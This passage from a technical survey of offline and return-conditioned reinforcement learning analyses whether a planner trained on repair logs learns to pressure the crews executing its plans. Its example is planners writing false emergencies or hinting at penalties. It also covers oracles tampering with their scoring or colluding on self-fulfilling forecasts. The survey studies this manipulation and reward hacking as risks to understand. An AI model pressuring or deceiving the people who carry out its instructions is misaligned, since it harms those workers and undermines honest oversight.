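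The Connect Four task is the most relevant to a planner whose plans other people carry out, because the luck comes from another player. The opponent plays perfectly, except that 20 per cent of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. A player can win by sound play or by stacking four pieces in that column and hoping that the opponent doesn't block them. Half of the log comes from a player that always tries to stack. When stacking works, the episode has the same return as a well-played win, and the model learns from both. Paster and colleagues expect other agents to be the largest source of chance in most real settings.

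A cooperative crew has the same effect as a careless opponent. Suppose some dispatchers allowed two hours for a five-hour repair, and a few crews finished in time because they had an unusually skilled fitter. These episodes have some of the highest returns in the log. If the log doesn't record who was on each crew, a planner asked for such a return will write two-hour plans for every crew.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) makes the same point about games, where a high return may only reflect an adversary's weak play. It describes the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to address this problem. The model trains on *minimax* returns, the best a player can secure if the opponent always replies in the most damaging way. These returns are correct only if the same moves always lead to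 the same state, so the method can fail in games that also involve chance. It would also suit a utility poorly, because the planner would have to assume that the utility's own crews would respond to every plan in the most damaging way.

### What a guarantee requires

How much chance can the method tolerate? Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for episodes of *H* steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let *f* be the rule that sets the target return in each state. The theorem has three assumptions:

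- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the requested return with a probability of at least $\alpha$.
- **Near-determinism.** For every state and action there is one expected reward and one expected next state, and the probability of anything else is at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, so that $f(s) = f(s') + r$.

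The average shortfall between the return requested and the return achieved, $J(\pi_f)$, is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2.$$

If the environment is deterministic, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model achieves the return its users request. If they know the best achievable return and request it, the policy is optimal.

The bound loosens quickly as outcomes become more random. Suppose an episode has ten steps, so the highest possible return is 10, and a tenth of the recorded episodes achieve the target. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return. If a utility's crews change one plan in twenty enough to alter the result, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.05, and the bound is at least 2.4 even for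 a repair with two plans, where the highest possible return is 2. The actual loss may be much smaller, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

A better choice of target sometimes solves the problem. In one of their examples, a safe action returns slightly less than 1 and a gamble rarely returns exactly 1, so a user who requests the slightly lower return gets the safe action. In another, the only possible returns are 0 and 1, and neither target helps. A good action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the behaviour policy chose it in only 10 per cent of cases. In the other 90 per cent it chose a bad action, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time. (The original states this for a general $\epsilon$, here 0.1.) When the user requests a 1, the formula gives both actions a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the model picks each half of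 the time and succeeds in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent if it always chose the good action. Requesting a 0 is worse, since the model then takes the bad action about 99 per cent of the time.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) puts a more favourable construction on such cases. It attributes the failures to a mismatch between the success on which the model is conditioned and the objective by which people judge it. In the gambling game, the model is conditioned on "the return was exactly 1", while the judgement is about the average. Where the two agree, the paper argues, conditioning on success is a cautious way to improve on the behaviour policy. For a single decision, this follows from the reweighting formula. Let $q(a)$ be the success rate of action *a*, and $\bar{q}$ the success rate of the behaviour policy. The conditioned policy then succeeds at a rate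 of

$$\sum_a \beta(a)\,\frac{q(a)}{\bar{q}}\,q(a) = \bar{q} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar{q}},$$

where the variance is taken over the recorded actions. This is never lower than $\bar{q}$. In the example that no target could fix, it raises the success rate from 18 to 50 per cent. Both readings are correct, since the model does far better than the log and far worse than it could. When the actions barely differ in their success rates, the variance is close to zero and the policy hardly moves, which the paper calls over-conservatism. A utility that cares only whether a repair holds for thirty days could condition on exactly that and expect some improvement.

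Return coverage can be a problem even in deterministic tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one in which the model improves on the behaviour policy only when asked for a return above *H*/2, where *H* is the number of steps. The behaviour policy achieves such a return at most once in $10^{H/2}$ episodes, which is once in ten billion for twenty steps. A return-conditioned model needs whole episodes in which nearly everything went right, while a method based on the Bellman update would need examples of the individual steps, which are common.

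They found the same weakness in a simulation where a point moves across a plane towards a goal. The log held a hundred random walks. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, almost any walk that reached the goal had lost more in the ring than it gained, and neither RvS nor the Decision Transformer learned to get a positive return. With a reward that rose gradually towards the goal, both performed well, though not as well as Implicit Q-Learning (IQL).

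Return-conditioned models are better suited to a small log of good behavior. With 25 human demonstrations of a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, the Decision Transformer beat the methods based on Bellman updates. Those methods improved when they had 5,000 episodes of the same task.

Choosing which return to request is also difficult in practice. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained RvS and requested returns at 70, 90 and 110 per cent of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. On the half-cheetah's log from one mediocre policy, the score fell from 43.1 at the lowest request to 25.5 at the highest. On a two-legged walker's log with mediocre and expert runs, it rose from 65.1 to 106.2. A utility would need to try several targets with real crews to find out which kind of log it had.

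### Why episodes do not join

Stitching fails on the log of three pump episodes because the only recorded returns for the vibrating pump are 0 and −3. The Bellman update found a route from that state with a return of 13, but a return-conditioned model has no example of the vibrating pump followed by that return. With a target return of 0, the model leaves the pump at half speed. With a target of −3, it dismantles the pump, the target becomes −3 − (−2) = −1, and it greases the old bearing. Neither recorded return leads the model to the new bearing.

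Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited data, and they tested it with the moving point. In an easy version, some recorded episodes began at the test's starting place and moved up past the route to the goal, and others began at the side and went to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the methods with Bellman updates. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because it sees the history, and no recorded episode with that history had turned towards the goal. They then added episodes that led from the starting place in the wrong direction, and RvS failed too. They conclude that in the easy version RvS had followed the most common behaviour until it happened to reach a place where the requested return led it to the goal, rather than stitching episodes together.

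In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, a model trained only on random walks through a network of nodes, with a reward of −1 for each step, found shortest paths. This seems to contradict the previous point, but the illustration sets the target at every node to the highest possible return from there, whereas the standard procedure chooses one target at the start and subtracts rewards from it. A later repair was based on this difference.

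### Taking luck out of the target

ESPER replaces the return of each episode with the average return of similar episodes. First, a network sorts the episodes into clusters. It is trained on two competing objectives, which make an episode's cluster useful for predicting the player's actions but useless for predicting what the environment does next. The second objective keeps the network from grouping all the lucky episodes together. ESPER then trains a return-conditioned model on the average return of each cluster. In the gambling game, each action can form its own cluster. Every episode with the bad gamble is then assigned a return of −2.5, including those that paid 1, so a request for 1 leads only to the safe action.

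Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome exactly when knowing that outcome gives no extra information about how the environment responds to the actions. An earlier version of the proof used only the latest state and action. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem uses the whole history and requires a policy with memory. Paster and colleagues report that policies without memory also work well in practice. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and the clusters it finds. In a deterministic environment, it reduces to ordinary return-conditioning.

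Yang and colleagues object that ESPER ignores chance in the rewards themselves. They also point out that two clusters with the same average may contain very different behaviour, and a model asked for that average will mix them. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned code *z* for the rest of the episode instead of on a return. The code may contain information about future actions, but none about how chance turned out:

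$$I(r_t;\, z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(s_{t+1};\, z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step *t*, and *I* is *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. When the method is used, it samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimated return for a code equals the return the policy will get. The proof assumes perfect training and a log whose rewards and transitions match those of the real environment. The second assumption may be false if something missing from the log affected both the choices and the results. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, came close to the best possible result in the two-action problem that no target return could fix. On FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice, it did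 about as well as the Decision Transformer when the log was fairly good. When 70 per cent of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies.

Both repairs separate what the planner's action determines from what it doesn't. When people carry out the plans, this can keep a plan from being rated higher because its crew happened to be fast. But if a false emergency in the plan reliably makes crews faster, the higher return is an effect of the plan, so it remains in ESPER's average and in the value of Yang and colleagues' code. Removing luck may even make such a tactic easier to learn, because fast crews that got ordinary plans no longer obscure its effect.

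### Joining episodes after all

Neither repair was meant to solve stitching, and Yang and colleagues say theirs still falls short of it. As of August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described stitching as a weakness of pure return-conditioned imitation, which may struggle when the log doesn't contain the joined path.

Liu and colleagues' method, R²CSL, sets the target at every step to the highest return that the log contains from the current state, instead of following the usual rule of lowering the target by the reward received. They estimate this return with a regression fitted to a high quantile of the recorded returns, and they prove that in deterministic settings the resulting policy is at least as good as any that follows the usual rule.

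A single version of this step is not enough for the pump. The highest recorded return from a vibrating pump is 0, so the planner still leaves it at half speed. Liu and colleagues therefore add passes that relabel the log from the end of each episode to the beginning:

$$\tilde{g}_t = \max\big\{\, r_t + f^{*}(s_{t+1}),\;\; r_t + \tilde{g}_{t+1} \,\big\}$$

Here $f^{*}(s)$ is the highest return-to-go recorded from state *s* before the pass. For the vibrating pump that the crew dismantled, the old label was −3. The best recorded return from a dismantled pump is 15, so the new label is −2 + 15 = 13. The planner now requests 13, dismantles the pump, requests 15 and fits the new bearing. The Bellman update also gave 13, and relabelling works in much the same way, by carrying the value of a good ending back into an episode that ended badly. In a deterministic setting, *H* − 1 passes are enough to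 find the best policy that the log covers.

R²CSL raised RvS's total score over nine robot logs to 601.9, from 523.7 with the best of the three fixed targets. The Decision Transformer gained less, rising from 672.6 to about 688. The differences between methods are clearest in the medium-sized maze of AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to join parts of recorded routes. On one log from this maze, the Decision Transformer scored 0 and its R²CSL version scored between 2.4 and 3.4. Adding a learned value function to the R²CSL version raised its score to about 50. QT, an existing method that also combines return conditioning with a learned value function, scored 59.3.

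R²CSL does not correct for luck and may make its effects worse. In Yang and colleagues' example, the highest recorded return is the 100 that occurs once in a hundred tries, and the method would use that as its target return. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can be arbitrarily poor when chance affects outcomes, and call this an open problem for return-conditioned methods.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) also uses value functions. Its model, Q-ALIGN DT, first learns action values from the log, mostly with a standard form of Q-learning but with IQL for the mazes. It then uses those values to align a Decision Transformer's behaviour with the return its users request. The paper also modifies the network, because earlier work had found that ordinary transformers make too little use of the return tokens. Its main tests are the same robot and maze tasks, which involve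 almost no chance, so they give little evidence of how the method handles lucky crews. The method also brings back the Bellman update, which risks inflating the values of plans that nobody has tried.

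## Which incentive does the absence of execution feedback remove?

A planner can have an "incentive" to influence its executors in at least three senses, and training on a closed log removes the incentive in only one of them. Training can no longer reward the planner for its own successes at influence. But influence can still count as a way to a higher return, and the log does not determine what the trained planner will pursue after crews start following its plans.

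### Three senses of the word

Some of the water utility's dispatchers described routine jobs as emergencies. Suppose a crew takes five hours to fit a bearing when the plan describes the job accurately, and four when the plan falsely describes it as an emergency. Both repairs hold, so the returns are −5 + 20 = 15 and −4 + 20 = 16.

A *scoring incentive* exists if influence would raise the quantity that training is meant to maximise. Here that quantity is the expected return, and the false emergency adds one point to it. The incentive comes from the task and the scoring, so it exists before anyone trains a planner.

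*Reinforcement* happens during training. If the planner writes a false emergency into a plan, perhaps by accident, and the crew hurries in response, the update makes such plans more likely because this one worked.

An *aim* is a property of the finished model. A planner aims at the outcome if it selects plans by their predicted effect on it. If the crews stopped believing claims of an emergency, such a planner would switch to another way of hurrying them, while one that had only picked up the dispatchers' wording would keep writing "emergency" even though it no longer worked.

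### A test on a causal diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the scoring incentive a precise form. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects, and certain variables are marked as the decision and the utility (the score). In one of their examples, a system recommends posts to a user and earns a point for every click. The posts affect the clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions. For the utility's planner, the indirect route is

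$$\text{plan} \to \text{crew's sense of urgency} \to \text{hours out of service} \to \text{return}.$$

A second route runs through the crew's knowledge of what to do.

A decision has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if changing *X* is a means by which the decision raises its score. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some alternative decision *d* with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o],$$

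where *o* is what the planner observes and *U* is the score. $U_{X_d}$ is the score if *X* took the value it would have had under *d* while everything else followed the actual decision. In the example, the optimal plan is the false emergency, with a score of 16. If the planner sends that plan but the crew feels only as much urgency as an honest plan would cause, the job takes five hours and the score is 15. The two numbers differ, so the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the crew's sense of urgency.

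Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. Checking whether such an incentive is possible therefore requires no numbers.

The test has limits, most of which the paper states. It ignores side effects. If hurried repairs exhaust the crew and exhaustion doesn't affect the score, the planner has no instrumental control incentive on exhaustion, even though its plans cause the exhaustion. The test also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and whoever draws the diagram must already know what affects what. For a planner, the choice of variables matters a good deal. If the diagram had a single variable for "the crew's conduct", the test would find an incentive for every useful plan, because an honest instruction also works by changing what the crew does. The diagram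 needs separate variables for urgency and knowledge so that the test can distinguish pressure from information.

Read literally, the test gives a result that seems odd at first: offline training creates no incentive to influence any actual crew. No crew carries out the planner's plans during training. A value estimate learned from the log scores them instead, so the path runs directly from the plan to the estimate. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similarly structured redesign of the recommender, which rewards it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. However, that model must predict what the original user would click, excluding the effect of any changes that earlier posts made to the user's opinions.

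An ordinary value estimate fails that condition. It is based on records of crews who hurried because they were told there was an "emergency", so it gives the false emergency 16 points and the honest plan 15. The scoring incentive now comes from the estimate instead of the crews, and a planner that maximises the estimate will choose the false emergency even if it has never pressured anyone.

### What a closed log takes away

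The best argument for closed logs is about timing. The crews finished every recorded job before training began, so nothing the planner writes can change a recorded result. Two update rules show what this removes. A common online method moves the planner's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

while a method that imitates the better part of a log, as Implicit Q-Learning does in its last step, moves them in the direction

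$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[w(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the change in parameters that makes plan *a* more likely, *R*(*a*) is the return that followed the plan, and *w*(*a*) is a weight that rises with the plan's estimated value. Both rules make successful plans more likely. Online training samples plans from the planner's own policy $\pi$, so if the planner declares a false emergency by accident, the average includes that plan and the hour it saved. Offline training takes plans from the log *D*, which contains the dispatchers' false emergencies but none of the planner's accidents, and gives those false emergencies more weight than the dispatchers' honest plans.

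An offline planner therefore can't try one phrase after another on the crews and keep whatever works. It also can't influence its future training data. If an online planner flattered crews into reporting fewer hours than they worked, it would soon be training on those reports.

Gilbert and colleagues call offline policies less prone to reward hacking because of these two limits. But they also distinguish between behavioural feedback, in which a system learns from the data its own actions produce, and control feedback, in which its actions affect how the environment behaves later. Offline reinforcement learning removes only behavioural feedback. The white paper's comments on manipulation concern contextual bandits, simpler learners often used to target advertisements, which keep behavioural feedback and ignore control feedback. It says these learners lack the capacity to plan manipulation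 over longer periods. A planner trained offline on whole episodes doesn't have that limitation, because its value estimates include a plan's effects on the crew's later conduct.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for training on a fixed dataset in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system, the Predictor, estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. They require its training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the objective and updates depend only on the dataset and prior probabilities. The Predictor's deployed outputs never produce a training signal, and developers never choose between versions based on the results of deploying them. The intended effect, according to *AI Safety* (2026), is that the Predictor can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing that change doesn't increase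 its training objective.

A planner trained on returns meets only part of this standard. Its dataset is fixed, but Bengio and colleagues also exclude reward functions that induce a preference for some future states of the world over others, and the utility's scoring of repairs does exactly that. Their system would also treat a false emergency differently. It would store the plan's wording as something a dispatcher claimed, and the Predictor could learn that such claims make crews hurry without gaining anything by making one. (The paper sets requirements for this labelling but gives no finished algorithm.)

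The scoring incentive can return when someone uses such a predictor to choose plans. If a program asks it to forecast the returns of a thousand draft plans and sends the crew the one with the best forecast, the plan with the false emergency is chosen again. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. They add a guardrail that withholds an output if the predicted odds of a specified harm are too far above what they would be if the system gave no answer. The guardrail would block the false emergency only if someone had listed pressure on crews as a harm.

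Return-conditioned models are closer to the Predictor than value-based planners are. Their training rewards them only for matching the recorded plans, and the preference for a high return is introduced when a dispatcher requests one. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks (2022) argues that such models have several safety advantages when they are trained on human conduct and then asked for a high reward. They do no dangerous exploration during training, which he notes is also true of other offline methods. They can also absorb values that the reward leaves out. If the people in the data never knock over a vase, a model trained on that data probably won't either, even if the reward function doesn't penalize it. They should also show fewer novel behaviours, including reward hacking, deception and resistance to being turned off. However, their performance is limited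 to roughly that of the best humans.

Marks isn't very confident in this reasoning and describes it as something between "suggestive argument sketches" and attempts to justify an intuition. He gives several reasons why it might fail:

- A model may respond to novel situations with novel behaviour.
- It may imitate people by a method whose variations are hard to foresee. If it works by planning three steps ahead in a learned model of the world, a change to four steps could alter its behaviour in a direction that people find unintuitive.
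- Deception may be only a small departure from desirable behaviour, so it could appear suddenly.
- The approach doesn't address models that acquire aims of their own.

A commenter added that the model might behave erratically near a vase, because the people in the data had avoided vases, leaving no examples of what to do there. Marks agreed that this kind of distribution shift remains a problem. Another commenter pointed out that each action in a series can look human even if no human would take the whole series.

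The vase argument also depends on the people in the log having behaved well. Suppose the dispatchers wrote false emergencies in 10 per cent of their plans, and that a certain high return followed 40 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the honest plans. By the reweighting formula for return-conditioned models, a model asked for that return writes a false emergency with probability

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.04}{0.22} \approx 0.18.$$

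The request nearly doubles the rate. Marks's argument is a reason to expect fewer new forms of influence, but it doesn't apply to the forms that dispatchers already used.

### Oracles scored on answers that nobody reads

An older proposal is meant to remove the scoring incentive itself. In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. If it is scored on accuracy, it can raise its score by giving self-fulfilling answers. For example, a trusted forecast that a company will fail may drive away its customers and so cause the failure.

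Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle* to prevent this. After the oracle has answered, a random event with a small probability, called an erasure, may hide the answer. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits to see what happens and scores it. Otherwise the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. For an answer *o* about a quantity *F*, the reward is

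$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure *E* happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. An example is $-(F-o)^2$. Since only erased answers can earn anything, the best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value to expect if nobody reads it. The design relies on an independence condition:

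$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) \quad \text{for every } o.$$

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased, company *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If it was public, the company made 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An oracle that learned from public forecasts would raise its forecast for this company until it matched the profit at 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned only from erased episodes, and its error on those fell to zero. Its public forecasts remained inaccurate because publishing them changed the profits.

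A closed log resembles a long series of erasures, because nobody had read the new system's outputs when the recorded events took place. For a forecaster, this can be enough. Suppose the utility trains a model on old vibration readings to forecast which bearings failed within thirty days. The bearings failed or held long before the model existed, so the condition is met for every forecast it could make during training. (It would not be enough if crews had acted on another system's forecasts at the time, since the log would then include the effects of those forecasts.)

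A planner can't change the recorded results either, but it learns from how those results varied with the recorded plans. For a planner, the corresponding condition is that the expected result *F* in a situation *s* is the same whichever plan *a* the dispatcher chose:

$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid s, a) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid s) \quad \text{for every recorded } a.$$

At the utility, the recorded return depends on the plan, averaging 16 after a false emergency and 15 after an honest plan. If it didn't, the log would be useless for planning, because every plan would have the same estimated value. The planner learns to order a new bearing because the results depended on the plans, and it can learn to write false emergencies for the same reason.

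The utility can't solve this by erasing some of the planner's plans, because no crew carries out an erased plan, so there is no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar problem with medical questions. The counterfactual oracle gives useful information about whether a treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. People always read its answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking it questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make that outcome likely. The purpose of a plan is to bring about its result, so a planner does this all the time. A utility could restrict a planner to a list of approved plans, but the protection would come from the people who approved the list.

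### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restates the proposal in machine learning terms. The oracle learns continually from correct answers it did not help produce, and after each of its own answers, a random draw decides whether that case will be used for training. If the oracle can't predict the draw, its training cases can't differ systematically from the cases in which people use its answers. A closed log provides no such guarantee, since all its rows come from the past.

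Alex Turner objected that a physical system computes the score, so the oracle might tamper with it. One reply was that tampering seems much less likely if the system stores the answer with minimal processing and uses a simple formula to compare it with an independently produced label. Another commenter argued that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's parameters, wouldn't favour tampering. A trained model that minimises its true error will behave identically to one that minimises the error the system computes until they have an opportunity to tamper.

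Other objections concern leaks. Users still want to know an erased answer and may ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves say that users must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that operators would follow this rule. They also describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but accounts for people reading the other's. The two can then settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, which the erasures were meant to prevent. Rubi and Johannes write that, to rule this out, an oracle would have to predict a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist, and that nobody knows how to train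 for that. A commenter suggested a world in which nobody can ever read an oracle's predictions, which would differ less from the real one.

### What the trained system aims at

Even when a log meets the independence condition, it may not determine the trained system's objective. In the case Rubi and Johannes mainly consider, an oracle learns from historical data, which contains no example of its own predictions affecting an outcome. It might learn to predict what will happen given that people read its answer, or what would have happened without the answer. Both policies fit the log equally well, so training doesn't select between them, but their predictions can differ sharply once people act on the answers.

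A medical example in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how much this can matter. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. Suppose developers train two forecasters on records from before the hospital used forecasts, when such patients got no extra care. One reports the risk it has learned, and the other searches for the forecast that will turn out most accurate. Both report 90 per cent on the old records. In use, the first still reports 90 per cent, so the patient gets extra care and the forecast is badly wrong, with an expected squared error of 0.65. The second reports exactly 70 per cent, so the patient gets no extra care and has a 90 per cent risk of death, but the forecast's expected squared error is only 0.13.

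Hudson lists generalisation from purely historical data as one of four ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes even though developers never trained it to. The others are a model that searches for high-scoring predictions, selection pressures such as economic competition, and training methods that don't rely on gradients. An earlier paper on the Predictor's design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), raises the related concern that a system trying to maximise its long-term accuracy might succeed by making the world more predictable.

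Rubi and Johannes see some reason to hope that forecasters won't develop such an aim. Reporting an estimated probability is simpler than also calculating which report will score best, and the extra calculation gains nothing in training. They also think it plausible that a system trained this way will be *myopic*, meaning that it considers each answer separately and ignores the effect on later questions. When a commenter asked why anyone should worry about systems that aren't myopic, the reply was that myopia is more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards it and nobody can currently guarantee it or test for it.

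Bengio and colleagues are more confident. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, that few possible predictors do this, and that consequence-invariant training does not directly favour those that do. Their proof assumes this rarity and makes other assumptions about how training behaves.

Neither argument applies easily to a planner trained on returns. Its log contains many plans that affected outcomes, and its training directly favours the plans that did so best. The harm may also not require coordination, since one false word in one plan is enough to make a crew hurry. The simplicity argument is weaker too, because predicting which plan will score best is now the planner's task rather than an extra step.

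Return-conditioned models may be less inclined to aim at outcomes. In the discussion under his post, Marks explained that such a model, when asked for a given reward, tries to behave as in past episodes with that reward, which is different from trying to make the reward as likely as possible. His critic had argued earlier that larger models of this kind do more internal planning. If every dispatcher in the log used the word "emergency", no one could tell from the log whether a planner had learned just to use the word or to hurry crews. The difference would appear only after crews stopped responding to the word, when the first kind of planner would keep using it and the second might start threatening them with penalties for delay.

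## Can a planner learn from a log alone to influence the people who carry out its plans?

A planner can learn to influence its executors without seeing any of its own plans carried out. If pressured crews succeed more often in the log, most training methods will make the planner pressure crews at least as often as the dispatchers did. Experiments with a cooking game, simulated recommender systems and language models have produced related effects, though none involved a planner with a working crew.

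### A log of 1,000 jobs

Suppose the water utility's log holds 1,000 repair jobs, each with one plan and one result. A job succeeds if the crew finishes it that day and the repair holds for thirty days. In 900 jobs the dispatcher wrote a plain plan, and 450 of them succeeded. In the other 100 the plan pressured the crew with a false emergency or a hint about penalties for delay, and 80 succeeded. Assume that the two groups of jobs were equally difficult, so that the pressure caused the higher success rate.

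An imitator reproduces the dispatchers' habits, so it pressures the crew in 10 per cent of its plans and 53 per cent of its jobs succeed, the same rates as in the log. A return-conditioned model pressures the crew more often when a dispatcher asks it for a success. Of the 530 successful plans in the log, 80 pressured the crew, so by the reweighting formula the model writes such a plan with probability 80/530, or 15.1 per cent. A planner that maximises estimated value pressures the crew every time, because the estimated success rate is 0.8 with pressure and 0.5 without it.

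Value-weighted imitation, as in Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), falls in between. If the weight is $\exp(\beta Q)$ and $\beta = 10$, each pressuring plan counts about 20 times as much as a plain one ($e^{10 \times (0.8 - 0.5)} \approx 20$), and the planner pressures the crew in 69 per cent of its plans.

| Training method | Plans that pressure the crew | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 10% | 53% |
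| Conditioning on success | 15.1% | 54.5% |
| Value-weighted imitation, $\beta = 10$ | 69% | 70.7% |
| Value maximisation | 100% | 80% |

Success rises with pressure in this table because nothing else in the log distinguishes a good plan from a bad one. In a real log, some plans would also have better diagnoses than others, and a planner could raise its success rate by learning from those differences. But if pressure also helps when the diagnosis is right, a value maximiser will write plans that diagnose the problem well and also pressure the crew.

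The 15.1 per cent is also what the utility would get if it threw away every failed job and imitated the rest, which sounds like a sensible way to clean a log. (The figure would rise again if the utility retrained the model on its own results.)

### What pessimism prevents

A simple form of pessimism scores each type of plan at its recorded success rate minus two standard errors. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ over *n* jobs, this is

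$$\hat{p} - 2\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

Plain plans score 0.5 − 2 × 0.017 = 0.47 and pressuring plans score 0.8 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.72, so the pessimistic planner still pressures the crew every time. To stop it, the developers would have to subtract about thirteen standard errors instead of two.

Now suppose that only five plans in the log pressured the crew and four of those jobs succeeded. The success rate is the same, but the score falls to 0.8 − 2 × 0.179 = 0.44, so the planner chooses the plain plan. Pessimism can therefore restrain influence that is rare in the log, but it can fail while the influence is still rare. Ten pressuring plans with eight successes score 0.55, which is higher than the score for 900 plain plans.

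Even five jobs may be enough if the crew is lucky. With a true success rate of 80 per cent, all five succeed about a third of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, the score is 1, and this version of pessimism gives no protection. A better formula for small samples would help, but pessimism would still measure the amount of evidence for a plan, not the plan's decency. If a dispatcher had ordered a cheap bearing test first in five cases and four had succeeded, that plan would also score 0.44, and the planner would avoid the test too.

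The rarity of a type of plan also depends on how the planner groups situations. If the 100 plans that pressure people are spread evenly over fifty kinds of fault, there are only two for each kind. But a neural network that treats similar faults alike can pool these plans, and may then have plenty of evidence that pressure works.

### A plate within reach

The log of 1,000 jobs already contains examples of the influence. Hong and colleagues tested whether an agent could also work out a way of influencing people that was not in its log. Their agent chooses one move at a time instead of writing a plan, but its partner is a person who can respond freely, as a crew can.

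They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. The cooks put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, as often as they can before time runs out. At each step, a cook can stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

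For the first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 episodes of 1,200 steps each in which pairs of people played the ordinary game. In five more episodes, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The other player didn't know this and couldn't predict what their partner would do, so the two often got in each other's way. The log came to 30,000 steps.

The agent was given a different task from the players. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. People playing for the ordinary score had no reason to do either, so the agent could do well only if it changed what its partner did. Hong and colleagues relabelled the recorded rewards to fit the new scoring and trained the agent with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL).

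Hong and colleagues compared the CQL agent with an agent that imitated the whole log, one that imitated only the ten best-scoring episodes, and one trained by Fictitious Co-Play, in which an agent practises in a simulator with a population of artificial partners. Ten people played with the agents, for 30 games of 400 steps per kitchen and method. The CQL agent had the highest average score under both the ordinary and the new scoring, and its lead was larger under the new one. Hong and colleagues attributed the Fictitious Co-Play agent's lower score to its artificial partners, which had not prepared it for people who play badly.

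In the kitchen where the partner's deliveries counted double, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and leave to fetch ingredients for the next soup. In the game that the paper illustrates, the partner drops an onion, picks up the plate and serves the soup. Hong and colleagues found no example of this manoeuvre in the log. Players in the log put down plates after mistakes and picked up nearby plates, but only as separate events, which stitching joined.

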